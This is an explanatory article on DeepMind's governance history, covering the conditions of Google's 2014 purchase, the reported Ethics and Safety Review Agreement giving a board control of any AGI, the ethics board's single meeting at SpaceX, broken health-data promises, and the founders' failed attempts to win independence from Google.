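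Huppert replied that the arrangement was more radical than the one Bracken wanted, because directors owe their company confidentiality, while the reviewers could say anything in public. Both men had a point, though Bracken was asking for power and Huppert was defending candour. Bracken's remedy might not have worked, because Alphabet owned DeepMind outright and an owner can usually replace directors who obstruct it.

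### "Never" linked to Google

In 2016 DeepMind promised that patient data would never "be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". A spokeswoman repeated the promise to Digital Health News in July 2017 and said DeepMind would never commercialise the data.

In June 2018 the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) doubted that such a promise could last. It asked what would happen if Alphabet told DeepMind Health to do something it had promised not to do, or if a new chief executive took over. Huppert said Suleyman had offered assurances of independence from Google and Alphabet, according to BloombergQuint's *Alphabet's DeepMind Should Clarify Profit Model, Panel Says* (2018). The panel wanted something firmer and recommended that DeepMind find ways to make its public commitments survive a change of leadership or a decision by its owners.

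The report also pointed out that the word "connected", which DeepMind used in one version of the promise, was already a problem. A breast cancer project was going to store its scans on Google's cloud service. That was probably safe, but a patient who had read the promise might well feel misled. King (2018) responded by praising the reviewers' "robust challenges".

Five months later, in November 2018, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google's new health division. DeepMind defended the change to Hodson, saying that the contracts had not yet moved and could do so only if the hospitals agreed, and that Google would not be free to use the records for its other products. A spokesperson also said that the panel had suited a British company but probably wouldn't suit a global one. The legal scholar Julia Powles, who had written about the Royal Free case with Hodson, called the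 move "trust demolition".

DeepMind's defence covers what most patients probably feared, that Google would combine their medical records with their searches or use the records to sell advertising. No evidence has emerged that it did. Hospitals could also refuse consent, as Yeovil's hospital trust did when the contracts moved in 2019. DeepMind kept its promise not to misuse the data, but it had also promised not to associate the data with Google's products, and Streams was about to become one. That broke the separation people had relied on to prevent misuse.

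The panel had identified the problem in time and in public, and this made no difference. Google retired Streams in 2021.

### From distraction to "humanist superintelligence"

In September 2023, Suleyman was still calling existential risk "a completely bonkers distraction" (Confino, 2023, *AI's existential threat is a 'completely bonkers distraction'*). By then he had left Google and was running a start-up. He thought there were "like 101 more practical issues" to discuss, but he also wanted governments to limit recursive self-improvement, among other things.

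Suleyman became head of Microsoft's AI division in 2024. According to Bloomberg (2025), Microsoft's deal with OpenAI restricted what he could build until 2025, when a revised agreement allowed him to announce new goals. That November, in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he said Microsoft would build extremely capable AI that always works in the service of people. In a commentary on the same idea, he wrote that the aim was a superintelligence that was "contained, value-aligned" and focused on human well-being, rather than superintelligence "at any cost".

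This is a large change from 2015, when Suleyman compared AI to tools such as tractors, which nobody tries to contain. By making containment a goal, he accepted that the builders of a very capable machine have to work to control it and might fail. He may have changed his mind because the technology improved so quickly, which would be a good reason. But he also began to talk about safe superintelligence when his employer became free to build it.

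Suleyman also came to expect automation much sooner. In 2016 he thought large-scale replacement of human workers was decades away. In February 2026 he told the *Financial Times* that AI would be able to do most office work within 12 to 18 months.

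## What did Google agree to when it bought DeepMind?

Google agreed to set up an ethics and safety board and to keep DeepMind's technology out of military and intelligence use. Hassabis confirmed both conditions on the record within a year of the sale. Google also reportedly signed a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, that would give the board control of any AGI DeepMind built. The evidence for this contract is much weaker, because it comes from one unnamed person and nobody has published the text. Google owns all of DeepMind's shares, so there may be nobody who could enforce even a well-written contract.

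### Why the founders sold

Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, because he thought this was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a *New York Times* investigation based on more than 80 interviews, traces his change of mind to an auction in late 2012. Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto had trained a neural network to recognise common objects with surprising accuracy, and they offered themselves to the highest bidder. DeepMind bid but quickly dropped out. Hinton stopped the auction when Google had bid $44m, because he and his students wanted to work there.

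The auction showed Hassabis that large companies would pay almost anything for the people he needed. Raising money was also getting harder for him because Thiel had stopped investing. According to *Book review*, Hassabis disliked the time and effort fundraising took.

Hodson, however, writes that Hassabis didn't need to sell, because DeepMind had plenty of cash and he had sketched a plan to pay for research by designing games. Both accounts could be true if the cash was enough for the next year or two but not to build AGI. The games plan looks unrealistic in hindsight. In 2017 DeepMind spent £200m on staff alone and lost £282m, and Hassabis's previous games studio had closed.

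The LessWrong reviewer thinks Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) makes the same point about money, which OpenAI and Anthropic were still struggling to raise twelve years later. The reviewer adds that, as those two companies show, an independent laboratory could have raised enough, though with difficulty. This objection is weaker than it looks, because much of their money came from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. They also raised it after AI had become fashionable, whereas in 2013 Hassabis had a program that played Atari games to show investors.

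### Facebook, Musk and the order of the questions

By the end of 2012 both Google and Facebook wanted to buy DeepMind, and Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating. According to a passage of Mallaby's biography excerpted in the *Wall Street Journal*, the founders' tactic was to ask possible buyers about research budgets and safety before discussing the price.

Discussing price last made sense for founders who cared more about the laboratory than the money. A buyer that has already accepted a safety board can't easily ask for a discount in return, and its answers show the founders what it would be like to work for. But Mallaby wrote with Hassabis's cooperation, and saying that money came last flatters Hassabis.

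The founders turned down a bigger payout from Facebook, which does support the story, but accounts differ on why. Metz and colleagues report that Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg would not agree to the founders' conditions on safety and military use. Mallaby writes that Hassabis rejected Zuckerberg because Zuckerberg couldn't see that AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. According to some early news reports, Facebook ended the talks. The first two explanations are compatible, but only the first makes safety the deciding issue, and nobody has shown that the founders would have accepted Facebook's money if Zuckerberg had agreed to an ethics board.

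Elon Musk invested in DeepMind and later bid for it himself, trying to keep it from Google. In Time's *The Control Key* (2023), his biographer Walter Isaacson writes that Musk put $5m into the company to monitor it, after his conversation with Hassabis about Mars. A few weeks later Musk described DeepMind to his friend Larry Page, Google's co-founder. This may have helped to interest Google in the company, although Page also saw the Atari program for himself.

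When Musk learned of Google's plans in late 2013, he urged Hassabis not to sell. "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry," he said, according to Isaacson in Fortune (2023). He also tried to raise money for his own bid with Luke Nosek, a co-founder of PayPal, Business Insider reports. Mallaby dates Musk's attempt to early 2014 but barely explains why DeepMind refused him. Without Thiel's support, Musk might not have been able to raise enough money.

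Isaacson links Musk's alarm to a quarrel at his 2013 birthday party, where Page said that machines might be the next stage of evolution and called Musk a "specist" for preferring humans. Metz and colleagues place what sounds like the same quarrel at a party in July 2015, eighteen months after the sale. If they are right, the quarrel can't have prompted Musk's bid, though the two men may have had the argument more than once.

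Page's opinion matters more than the date. If he thought it acceptable for machines to replace people, the founders were selling their AGI project to a company whose co-founder didn't share their worry about extinction, which made a check on the owner more important. Musk shared their worry, but selling to him would have put AGI under one man's control, and there is no evidence that he offered to accept a board.

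### Why the price runs from $400m to $650m

Google confirmed the purchase but never published a full account of what it paid, so the early figures came from leaks. The Information, a technology news site, reported more than $500m. A few weeks later, *Do data robots need their own set of ethics?*, from the Center for Journalism Ethics, put the price at $400m. Hodson gives $600m, Metz and colleagues give $650m, and Mallaby gives £400m.

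The gap between the lowest and highest prices, $400m and £400m, may come from confusing pounds with dollars. *Google Acquires London-based AI Company DeepMind for $500m* (Mobile Marketing Magazine, 2014), published the day after the news broke, converted $500m to £302m, or about $1.66 to the pound. At that rate, £400m was about $660m.

This doesn't explain the prices in between. Sources may have counted the money differently. Hodson writes that the founders and early employees had to stay for years to receive all their compensation, an arrangement called an earn-out, and some sources might include such payments while others leave them out. The best estimate is about $650m, because Mallaby and the *New York Times* reporters had the most access and roughly agree.

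DeepMind had only 50 to 75 employees at the time, about 30 of them with doctorates in deep learning, and no commercial product, according to an Ars Technica article excerpted in Afflictor's *An Ethics Board Will Have The Authority To Determine How Google Is*. At $650m, Google paid between $9m and $13m per employee, compared with the nearly $15m each it had paid for Hinton and his two students. Google was mostly buying people, who could resign if they disliked how it treated them, which gave the founders leverage to ask for unusual terms.

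### How the public heard about the board

On 26 January 2014, Amir Efrati reported in The Information, citing two people familiar with the deal, that Google had agreed to establish an ethics board to make sure nobody abused DeepMind's technology. Google itself didn't announce the board, so the public didn't learn who would sit on it or what it could do.

Nobody knows who the two people were or why they talked. If they came from DeepMind's side, the leak helped them because Google would find it harder to drop a promise that reporters knew about.

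In one of the first reactions, Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* opened with a sarcastic "Nothing to worry about here", then said it was unclear how the board would work, who would be on it or when anyone would consult it. It added that DeepMind didn't seem sinister, since its software had mostly been used in e-commerce and games. In another, the Ars Technica writer thought the board would decide how Google could use AI research in general, which would have given a company of 75 people a great deal of power over one of the biggest companies in the world.

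Bianca Bosker of the *Huffington Post* connected the board to Legg's 2011 remarks about extinction. Her article also described what James Barrat, who had written a book on the dangers of AI, hoped the board would do. According to the Center for Journalism Ethics, his five proposed policies included rules on when a system may physically harm people, limits on psychological manipulation, and a way to prevent "the concentration of excessive power". The last is the hardest for such a board to deliver, because power is most likely to concentrate in the company that sets up the board.

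The centre was more generous and wrote that Google had set an important precedent for the industry. Popular Science had the better response, since it asked the questions whose answers would determine whether the board mattered, and Google has never answered them in public.

### The conditions, one at a time

Reports of the deal mention five conditions, and the evidence for some of them is much better than for others.

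| Condition | Main sources | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An ethics and safety board | The Information in 2014, Hassabis from 2015 | Strong for the promise, poor for the board's powers |
| No military or intelligence use | Hassabis in 2015, Metz and colleagues in 2023 | Strong, though the wording is unknown |
| A separate laboratory in London that runs its own research | Hodson in 2019, and how DeepMind operated after the sale | Good for the practice, poor for any written term |
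| Google can't take over the intellectual property alone | Hodson in 2019 | Weak |
| The board controls any AGI | Hodson in 2019 | Weak, one unnamed person |

Google clearly promised a board. Hassabis told the journalist Steven Levy in January 2015 that it was part of the acquisition agreement, but he called it an independent advisory committee. A year later he told The Guardian that it was "an internal board". Metz and colleagues report that the founders had insisted on an independent board of technologists and ethicists to oversee AGI. An advisory committee, unlike an overseer, can't forbid anything, so Google could have kept the promise Hassabis described to Levy without giving up any control.

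Hassabis also told Levy that the terms of the sale ruled out using DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes. Metz and colleagues mention only the military part. Because the ban was a term of the sale, it didn't depend on the ethics board ever meeting. But it apparently covered only technology that came from DeepMind, leaving Google free to sell the rest of its AI to anyone. The ban didn't stop Google from making a deal with the Pentagon in 2026. In Transformer, a former employee described trying to prevent that deal.

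Later events partly reflect the third condition. Hodson reports that Hassabis always insisted on staying in London and expected DeepMind to be a separate entity with access to Google's cash and computers. DeepMind did stay in London, and in 2019 Hodson found that Google had so far not interfered much with it, apart from taking over its health work. This doesn't prove that Google had signed anything, since it had good reason to leave the researchers alone anyway. They could easily have found work at Facebook or Apple.

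Hodson writes, in a single sentence on the subject, that DeepMind created an arrangement as part of the deal to prevent Google from "unilaterally taking control" of DeepMind's intellectual property. The word "unilaterally" suggests that Google could take control with somebody else's consent, but it isn't known whose. The arrangement didn't keep Google from using DeepMind's work. DeepMind's algorithms helped to cool Google's data centres, and in 2017 DeepMind billed other companies in the group £54m for services. Those bills suggest that Google treated DeepMind as a separate business, though companies with the same owner often bill one another for ordinary accounting reasons.

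### The Ethics and Safety Review Agreement

According to the unnamed source in Hodson's 2019 article, DeepMind and Google signed the contract in the year before the acquisition, and senior barristers in London drew it up. Barristers specialise in arguing cases in court, and company lawyers write most commercial contracts, so the choice suggests the founders wanted a contract that would hold up in court.

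The agreement gives the ethics board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it is created. Another source, close to both companies, told Hodson that all three founders sat on the board.

Google's willingness to sign is understandable. In 2013 most experts thought AGI was decades away, if it was possible at all, so a promise about it required nothing of Google that year. In return, Google got some of the most sought-after researchers in the world.

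Other outlets made the contract sound more settled than Hodson had. 9to5Google equated the board with DeepMind in its headline, *DeepMind will control any artificial general intelligence it creates, not Alphabet/Google*. Futurism described the board as controlled by Hassabis and his original team. Hodson had reported only that the founders were members. The three founders would control the board only if they held a majority, and nobody has reported how many members it has.

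Nobody has reported how the members get their seats either. If Google can appoint or remove them, the board isn't independent of Google. If the members choose their own successors, a handful of people could control AGI indefinitely without answering to anyone, which would conflict with Barrat's warning about concentrated power. Suleyman left Google in 2022, and it isn't known whether he lost his seat or whether anyone took it.

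The agreement also depends on somebody deciding that AGI exists. Some executives at other companies say it already does, and by their standard the board should be in charge now. Under Legg's definition of full AGI, the board might have to wait until the 2030s. If the decision is Google's, the company has an obvious reason never to declare that AGI exists, since that would put the board in charge. OpenAI and Microsoft had a similar problem in their contract, and agreed in 2025 that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. DeepMind's agreement may have a similar provision, but no account of the agreement mentions one.

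Even a fair decision that a system was AGI could come too late, because the scaling-up that Legg feared could happen before the decision or soon after it. A board that gets its power only once AGI exists also has no say in how the company builds it.

The reorganisations since 2014 also make it less clear whom the contract binds and which technology it covers. Google became a subsidiary of Alphabet in 2015, and 9to5Google wrote that the contract "presumably" applied to the new parent. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain. If their combined staff build an AGI, Google could argue that it isn't DeepMind's technology under the contract.

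### Does "solid legal backing" hold up?

Hodson's source claimed that the ethics board gave DeepMind "solid legal backing" to keep control of its most valuable and dangerous technology. DeepMind neither confirmed nor denied this, saying only that ethics oversight had been a priority "from the earliest days".

The main objection is that Google is DeepMind's only shareholder. Under English company law, a shareholder with a majority can vote to remove a company's directors, even if the company has promised them that they can stay. A company can make some rules in its constitution especially hard to change, but shareholders can still change them if they all agree, so a sole shareholder can change them alone. The founders therefore couldn't have protected AGI by writing the board into DeepMind's constitution and then selling every share.

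A separate contract is stronger, because Google can't change it without the other party's consent. But if the other party is DeepMind, Google, as its owner, could appoint directors who would agree to cancel the contract and would not sue Google to enforce it.

If Google broke the agreement, the researchers could quit, but any AGI they had built would stay with the company. British patent law gives employers the inventions that staff make in the course of their normal duties, and employers generally own the code their staff write too.

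The source could still be right if somebody outside Google's control can enforce the contract. The founders were selling their own shares, so Google may have made promises to them personally as part of the sale. English law has also let contracts give rights to people who didn't sign them since 1999, so the barristers could have named the board members in the contract. Or DeepMind could have placed the rights to its AGI in a separate trust before the sale. Competent lawyers would have known about these options, but Hodson's article doesn't mention any of them, and the backing isn't solid without at least one.

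Somebody with the right to sue would still need a useful remedy. Courts usually award money for a broken contract, but a founder would struggle to put a price on losing oversight of AGI, and Google could afford almost any sum. The useful remedy would be an injunction, a court order forbidding Google to use the technology without the board's approval. A judge might well grant one if the contract was clear, but the founders would have to sue their employer, which still owed them part of their money. Hodson reports, citing a source close to the company, that Alphabet had already delayed their earn-outs by two years.

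The founders' later behaviour is also evidence against the claim. In 2017 they tried to break away from Google, which responded by raising their pay and stock awards, according to ABS News Service's *Ego, Fear and Money* (2023). That article is a longer version of the *New York Times* investigation and also reports that the ethics board met only once. If the founders had been confident that they already had legal control of AGI, they would have had less reason to leave. This isn't conclusive, because they might also have wanted independence for other reasons, such as a say over products that fell well short of AGI.

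The agreement may have had more practical than legal force. Hodson argues that Hassabis's real hold over Google was the loyalty of his researchers, many of whom felt closer to him than to the parent company. If they would resign over a broken contract, Google had a reason to honour it whatever a court might decide. The threat of resignations was serious in 2014, when Google had just paid around $10m for each of them, but it would be much weaker once DeepMind had built an AGI, because Google would depend far less on researchers whose work a machine could do.

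## Did the ethics board ever meet?

The ethics board probably met once, on 14 August 2015, in a conference room at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. The public learned of the meeting only in 2023. Until then, DeepMind's leaders had confirmed that a board existed but refused to name its members or describe its work. Some doubt remains because nobody has shown that the group that met at SpaceX was the board in the contract that Hodson revealed.

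### What the founders said when asked

Rumours started almost at once. In February 2014, the philosophers Lin and Selinger (2014) pointed out in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board* that Google had bought seven robotics companies in a single month, and asked whether it was building a robot army. They conceded that this might be only gossip of the kind that spreads in an "information-vacuum", but also asked what worried DeepMind so much that it had insisted on a board.

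Hassabis mentioned the board in a film for the BBC's *Newsnight* in October 2014. A studio guest later posted a transcript on a blog, *Newsnight 02/10/2014 10:30pm (live)*, and thought the film was Hassabis's first official interview since the sale. Judging by the headline of 9to5Google's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google*, which drew on a magazine profile from the same year, Hassabis was still putting the board together.

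At the London event in June 2015, Suleyman refused to discuss the board's members or powers but said "we will make it public in due course". The SpaceX meeting took place ten weeks later, and nobody announced it.

Hassabis gave his fullest answer in January 2016, at a press conference about AlphaGo. "We have convened our ethics board, that's progressing very well," he told a reporter from The Guardian. He said the board discussed confidential matters, and that its purpose for the time being was to educate its members about the issues. He added that nothing major enough to announce had happened yet.

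A few months later he gave a little more detail in *How Google Plans to Solve Artificial Intelligence* (2016), an article in *MIT Technology Review*. He described a board of "philosophers, lawyers, and businesspeople" and said their names would probably come out "shortly". He didn't think DeepMind's engineers needed ethics advice yet when they planned experiments. He was also working on a similar external board for several companies to share, presumably the Partnership on AI. When the Partnership started that September, Suleyman said it would complement the internal board, not replace it.

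Suleyman still did not name the board's members at the TechCrunch Disrupt conference in December 2016. According to Nature World News (2016), he said the board was going to focus on fully general learning systems, and that the risks it was meant to address were decades away. The article is second-hand and seems to mix in some of his answers from 2015, so the wording may not be reliable. Still, "going to" is an odd way to describe a board that Hassabis had said was up and running eleven months earlier.

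Legg had done more than the other two founders to make people worry about AGI, but he seems to have left discussion of the ethics board to them. No public comment by him on the board's membership has turned up from these years.

### The Guardian's inquiry

The most thorough attempt to find the board came in January 2017, three years after the sale, in The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* The newspaper had asked both companies about the board many times, and Hassabis's reply at the press conference was the only answer it had ever got on the record. DeepMind wouldn't confirm whether the board had officially met. (Hassabis had said "convened", which could mean that he had held a meeting or only that he had chosen the members.)

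When asked whether it stood by his reply, DeepMind said in a statement that it was crucial to bring in independent experts from outside AI. It said these people would have long experience of ethical questions in other fields, and that teaching them about the state of the art would take a lot of time. It is unclear whether the statement described members who were still learning, as Hassabis had said a year before, or members DeepMind hadn't yet found.

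Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, told the Guardian he believed that Google's offer hadn't been the best one financially, and that DeepMind had accepted it partly because Google promised a "neutral" board, though he hadn't taken part in the negotiations. He called such boards a partial solution, and worried about what would happen if control of powerful AI went to the highest bidder.

### What came out in 2019 and 2021

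The next news of the membership came in 2019, when one of Hodson's unnamed sources said all three founders were on the board. The source spoke in the present tense, as if the board still existed, but Hodson didn't report whether it had ever met.

In May 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google had ended its long talks with DeepMind about independence. According to The Verge's summary, *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, the report didn't mention what had become of the original board. It did say that a separate board, staffed mostly by senior Google executives, would oversee DeepMind's work in future. The original board may still have existed, since the two could have had different jobs. But if it was active, it is odd that neither company mentioned it, because a working ethics board would have been an obvious answer to the bad publicity.

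### The meeting at SpaceX

A "safety council" held its "first and only meeting" at SpaceX, according to Musk's biographer, Isaacson, who made the meeting public in September 2023 in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*. Isaacson wrote that Larry Page had agreed after the sale to create the council with Musk as a member, which would have let Musk keep monitoring DeepMind after Google bought him out.

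Metz and colleagues added most of the detail three months later. Three people familiar with the meeting told them it took place just outside Musk's office, in a room with a window onto the rocket factory. Page came with his co-founder Sergey Brin and Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt. The other guests included Reid Hoffman, who had worked with Musk at PayPal, and Toby Ord, an Australian philosopher who studies existential risk.

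Musk and Page were on bad terms by then. They had quarrelled in front of other guests at a birthday party only about a month earlier, if Metz and colleagues have the date right. Page thought that many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and that the best would win. Musk replied that in that case humanity was doomed. Musk later said that Page calling him a "specieist" was "the last straw", and the two men reportedly stopped speaking soon after the party.

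The founders told the board that they were pushing ahead and knew the technology carried serious risks. Suleyman then gave a talk called "The Pitchforkers Are Coming". He warned that AI could greatly increase disinformation, and that the public would blame Google as AI replaced countless jobs. He thought Google would have to share its wealth and provide a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work.

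Musk agreed with him, but the Google executives didn't. Schmidt thought the worries were completely overblown, and Page expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed. No account of the meeting mentions a decision or a proposal the board could have voted on.

The founders had demanded a board to oversee AGI, but the best-documented argument at its meeting was about unemployment. Suleyman told Google's leaders to expect mass job losses in the coming years. This was consistent with his talk in London that June, but in October 2016 he publicly said such losses were decades away.

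The people invited also seem poorly chosen for a neutral board. Three of the overseers ran the company that owned DeepMind, and a fourth had tried to buy DeepMind. Of the people named in either account, only Ord was an ethicist. Musk concluded that the council was "basically bullshit". He was not an impartial judge of anything Google owned, but nothing in the other accounts contradicts him.

### How Musk's next project ended the group

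That December, *Why Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman are Funding Smart Machines* (Lashinsky, 2015) reported that Musk and Hoffman were backing OpenAI, a new laboratory that would compete with DeepMind. DeepMind had briefed both men on its plans, so they could hardly sit through another briefing. Hassabis was furious. According to a passage of Mallaby's biography quoted in *Book review*, DeepMind had invited the two men in good faith, and they "used what they had heard to double-cross him".

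Mallaby is giving Hassabis's view there, and whether it is fair depends partly on dates. Isaacson implies that the council met before Musk, disappointed, looked for other ways to make AI safe, including a meeting with President Obama in May 2015. That would put the SpaceX meeting in the spring of 2015 or earlier, before Musk was planning a laboratory. Metz and colleagues give an exact day in August, which is more likely to be right, because Isaacson doesn't date the meeting and may have told events out of order.

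If the meeting was in August, Musk already had the laboratory in mind when he hosted it. On 24 June he had answered "Agree on all" to a message from Sam Altman, later OpenAI's chief executive, about starting the project and recruiting for it. The exchange is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection drawn partly from a later lawsuit. In that case Musk can't have got the idea for a rival at SpaceX, but he listened to DeepMind's plans seven weeks after agreeing to help start a competitor, which is arguably worse than what Hassabis accused him of. None of the accounts mentions whether he told the others.

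Musk and Hoffman couldn't come back because of OpenAI, but that doesn't fully explain why nobody else did. The founders, the three Google executives and Ord could have found replacements and met again without them. Probably neither side wanted to badly enough. Schmidt and Page had found the worries exaggerated, and Hassabis had just learned what could happen when he shared his plans with powerful outsiders.

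### One board or two?

| Account | Name for the body | People named | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, early 2016 | Internal ethics board | None, only "philosophers, lawyers, and businesspeople" | "Convened" |
| Hodson, 2019 | Ethics Board | All three founders | Not reported |
| Isaacson, September 2023 | Safety council | Musk, Page, Hassabis, Schmidt, Hoffman | One |
| Metz and colleagues, December 2023 | Ethics board | Page, Brin, Schmidt, Hoffman, Ord | One |

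These four descriptions may all be of one board, or there may have been two bodies. One would be a board with legal powers over AGI under the contract, and the other an informal group of famous people who met once at SpaceX.

Metz and colleagues call the SpaceX meeting the first meeting of the board that the founders had insisted on when they sold the company, and report that the board "never had a second meeting". The known guests also fit the description of the board fairly well. Ord is a philosopher and Hoffman a businessman, and although nobody has named a lawyer, neither guest list is complete. The founders spent the meeting telling the others about AI and its risks, which is what Hassabis meant by educating the board.

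The case for two boards starts with a remark Hassabis made in 2016, five months after the SpaceX meeting and one month after OpenAI was founded. He told reporters that the board was "progressing very well". If there was only one board, it had met once and had just lost two members to a competitor. A second board with other members would make his statement true. But this argument depends on his being honest at a press conference, where he had a strong incentive to make the board sound successful.

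He also called it "internal". That spring he was using the word to distinguish DeepMind's own board from the one he wanted several companies to share, so an internal board could have had outsiders on it. This makes the word weaker evidence than it seems, though it is still an odd one for a group that included Musk.

The contract is a better reason to suspect that there were two bodies. Under it, the board was supposed to control any AGI, so it would be surprising if Google had given a seat to Musk, who had tried to stop the sale. It would be just as surprising if the founders had given seats to Page, Brin and Schmidt, since the board was meant to keep AGI out of Google's sole control. The people at SpaceX seem to have been there to listen to DeepMind's founders rather than to exercise any legal power.

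The report that the board never met again doesn't rule out a second body either. Someone who attended the SpaceX meeting would know whether that group met again, but not necessarily whether the founders and a few lawyers were meeting separately in London. Metz and colleagues cite three people for the meeting's location, but no particular source for their statement that there was never another.

The most likely explanation combines the two. The contract created a board, the SpaceX meeting was DeepMind's first attempt to fill it, and the attempt failed when Musk and Hoffman backed OpenAI. The founders kept their seats, so Hodson's source was right in 2019, but the board had no working membership. DeepMind then looked for new outsiders, which would explain why it was still telling The Guardian in January 2017 that bringing some in was crucial. The main problem with this reading is that in the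 spring of 2016 Hassabis described a board that already had philosophers, lawyers and businesspeople on it. If the reading is right, he was describing either the old group as if it still existed or a new one he expected to have soon.

The text of the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement could settle the matter if it names the members or sets out how to appoint them. The invitation to the SpaceX meeting could also settle it if it mentions the agreement. The lawsuit between Musk and Altman has already made some of Musk's emails from that summer public, so a document like this might still appear.

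Failing that, Ord would be the best witness. Unlike Musk and Hoffman, he wasn't involved with a rival laboratory, which could have kept him from a second meeting. He could say what DeepMind asked him to join, whether he signed anything, and whether anyone told him it was over. If he signed a letter of appointment under the agreement, there was one board. If he only agreed to fly to California for a discussion, there were probably two, or the board in the contract never had any outside members.

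### Whether the secrecy made sense

Hassabis and the spokesperson defended DeepMind's secrecy by telling The Guardian that the board dealt with confidential matters, that its members needed time to learn, and that it hadn't done anything worth announcing. Nick Bostrom gave the newspaper a stronger version of the argument. Since the board was for long-term questions, he thought it was probably more important to do it well than quickly. He couldn't think of another small company that had set up a way to make its buyer use its inventions ethically and safely, so DeepMind had no model to copy.

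These are decent reasons for a slow start and for private discussions, but they don't justify hiding the members' names. Directors of ordinary companies routinely discuss confidential matters, and anyone in Britain can look up their names. New members also don't have to finish learning about AI before the public hears that they have joined.

Other boards were open. The Guardian pointed to Lucid.AI, a Texas start-up that had publicly named the six members of its ethics board, and to DeepMind's own health reviewers. A better example is the council Google set up in 2014 to advise it on the "right to be forgotten", which lets Europeans ask search engines to remove some results about them. As Mizroch pointed out in *Google on Artificial-Intelligence Panic*, Google made that council public and opened its meetings, even though Schmidt helped to lead it. A year later, Schmidt attended the SpaceX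 meeting without anyone outside knowing.

A secret board might still restrain a company if its members have real power and use it, but it can't reassure outsiders, because they can't tell whether it still meets. That seems to have been the case with DeepMind's board, which had apparently not met for seventeen months when Bostrom defended its slow progress in January 2017. If DeepMind had published the names in 2015, readers would have seen that three of the overseers ran Google, and by the following spring a reporter would have asked Hoffman or Ord when the next meeting was.

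## Why did DeepMind's attempts to replace the board fail?

From 2015 to 2021, DeepMind's founders tried to get a new oversight board and partial independence from Google. They failed mainly because they had already sold the company. Google owned every share, paid for the research and increasingly wanted the results for its own products. The founders could threaten to leave, and this got them several offers and a pay rise, but they never got the board.

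DeepMind called these talks Project Mario. Most of the detail about the offers and sums comes from Mallaby's biography, which draws heavily on Hassabis's memory. The *Wall Street Journal* first reported in May 2021 that the talks had finally failed. Hassabis has since given up on the approach and now says, "Safety isn't about governance structures."

| When | Proposal | Who would have had the last word | Outcome |
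|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2016 | Separate Alphabet company with a 3-3-3 board | The three independents, if DeepMind and Alphabet disagreed | Got as far as a term sheet; Pichai objected |
| January 2017 | $5bn from outside, including $1bn pledged by Reid Hoffman | Not reported | DeepMind stayed with Google |
| June 2017 | Global interest company, with no shares | Its members and directors, under a charter | Undone within days of the announcement to staff |
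| 2018 | New terms with $15bn over ten years | Not reported | Collapsed |
| April 2021 | Review by a Google council | Senior Google executives | Google's substitute for independence |

### A separate company with nine directors

Google's reorganisation gave the founders a chance to replace the board. On 10 August 2015, four days before the SpaceX meeting, Page announced that a new parent company, Alphabet, would own Google. Search, advertising and YouTube would stay in Google under a new chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Projects further from that business, such as research on ageing, would become separate companies with their own chief executives. Mallaby reports that DeepMind was offered the same status that year. Its board would have had three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents.

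A majority of the nine-member board would have been five votes, so if the DeepMind and Alphabet members had voted as opposing blocs, either side would have needed at least two of the three independents to win. Without that support, Alphabet couldn't have rushed out a dangerous system for profit over DeepMind's objections, and DeepMind couldn't have continued a dangerous experiment over Alphabet's.

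But the independent members would have had only three of the nine votes, so they could not have blocked anything DeepMind and Google agreed on. The board was a good way to settle disputes between the two companies. It would have done little in 2023, when both were rushing to catch up with OpenAI.

The design also depended on who chose the independent directors. If Alphabet chose them, it would in effect have had six votes. If each side could reject the other's candidates, they would probably have settled on people neither expected to cause trouble. Either way, Alphabet, as the only shareholder, could probably have replaced the directors.

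In 2016 the talks got as far as a term sheet, a summary of the main points of a deal that usually isn't binding. Pichai objected that AI was central to Google's products. This was reasonable from his position, since he had told shareholders that spring that computing was moving from "mobile first" to "AI first", and Google would have struggled to build its future on AI while letting its most famous AI laboratory go. Google could use DeepMind's methods in almost everything it sold, whereas a company working on ageing could leave with little effect on the search business.

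*Book review* describes significant tension between Hassabis and Pichai around 2017. In Mallaby's account, Pichai seems to the reviewer a bit short-sighted about what AI might become. The reviewer thinks Google's founders understood this better but were no longer active enough in the company to make up for it. This helps explain why the two sides couldn't agree. Someone who sees AI mainly as a way to improve Google's products has a strong reason to keep DeepMind and little reason to give outsiders a say over AGI, which might never exist.

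### Five billion dollars from outside

By January 2017 the founders had a plan to raise $5bn outside Google, and Hoffman had pledged $1bn of it. He was a surprising ally, because thirteen months earlier he and Musk had backed OpenAI after listening to DeepMind's plans, and Hassabis had felt betrayed. But Hoffman was one of the few people who could offer that much to a laboratory with no product, and he had much more cash after Microsoft completed its $26bn purchase of LinkedIn, which he had co-founded, in December 2016.

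In the same month, DeepMind told The Guardian that bringing independent experts onto its ethics board was crucial. The statement may have been sincere, but a reader would not have guessed from it that the founders were seeking billions of dollars to loosen Google's control.

Even with $5bn, the founders could not buy DeepMind unless Google agreed to sell. The money was useful mostly because it strengthened their threat to resign, since they could use it to start another laboratory and hire their old colleagues. But leaving would have meant giving up their code, Google's computers and possibly part of their own payment from the original sale to Google. Google could also counter the threat cheaply by paying people more to stay, which Metz and colleagues report it did in 2017.

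The $5bn would have covered almost fourteen years of losses at the 2017 level of £282m, or about $360m. By 2019 the annual loss had risen to £477m, around $660m, according to *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, and at that rate the money would have run out in under eight years. An independent DeepMind would also have lost the fees it charged Google for its services.

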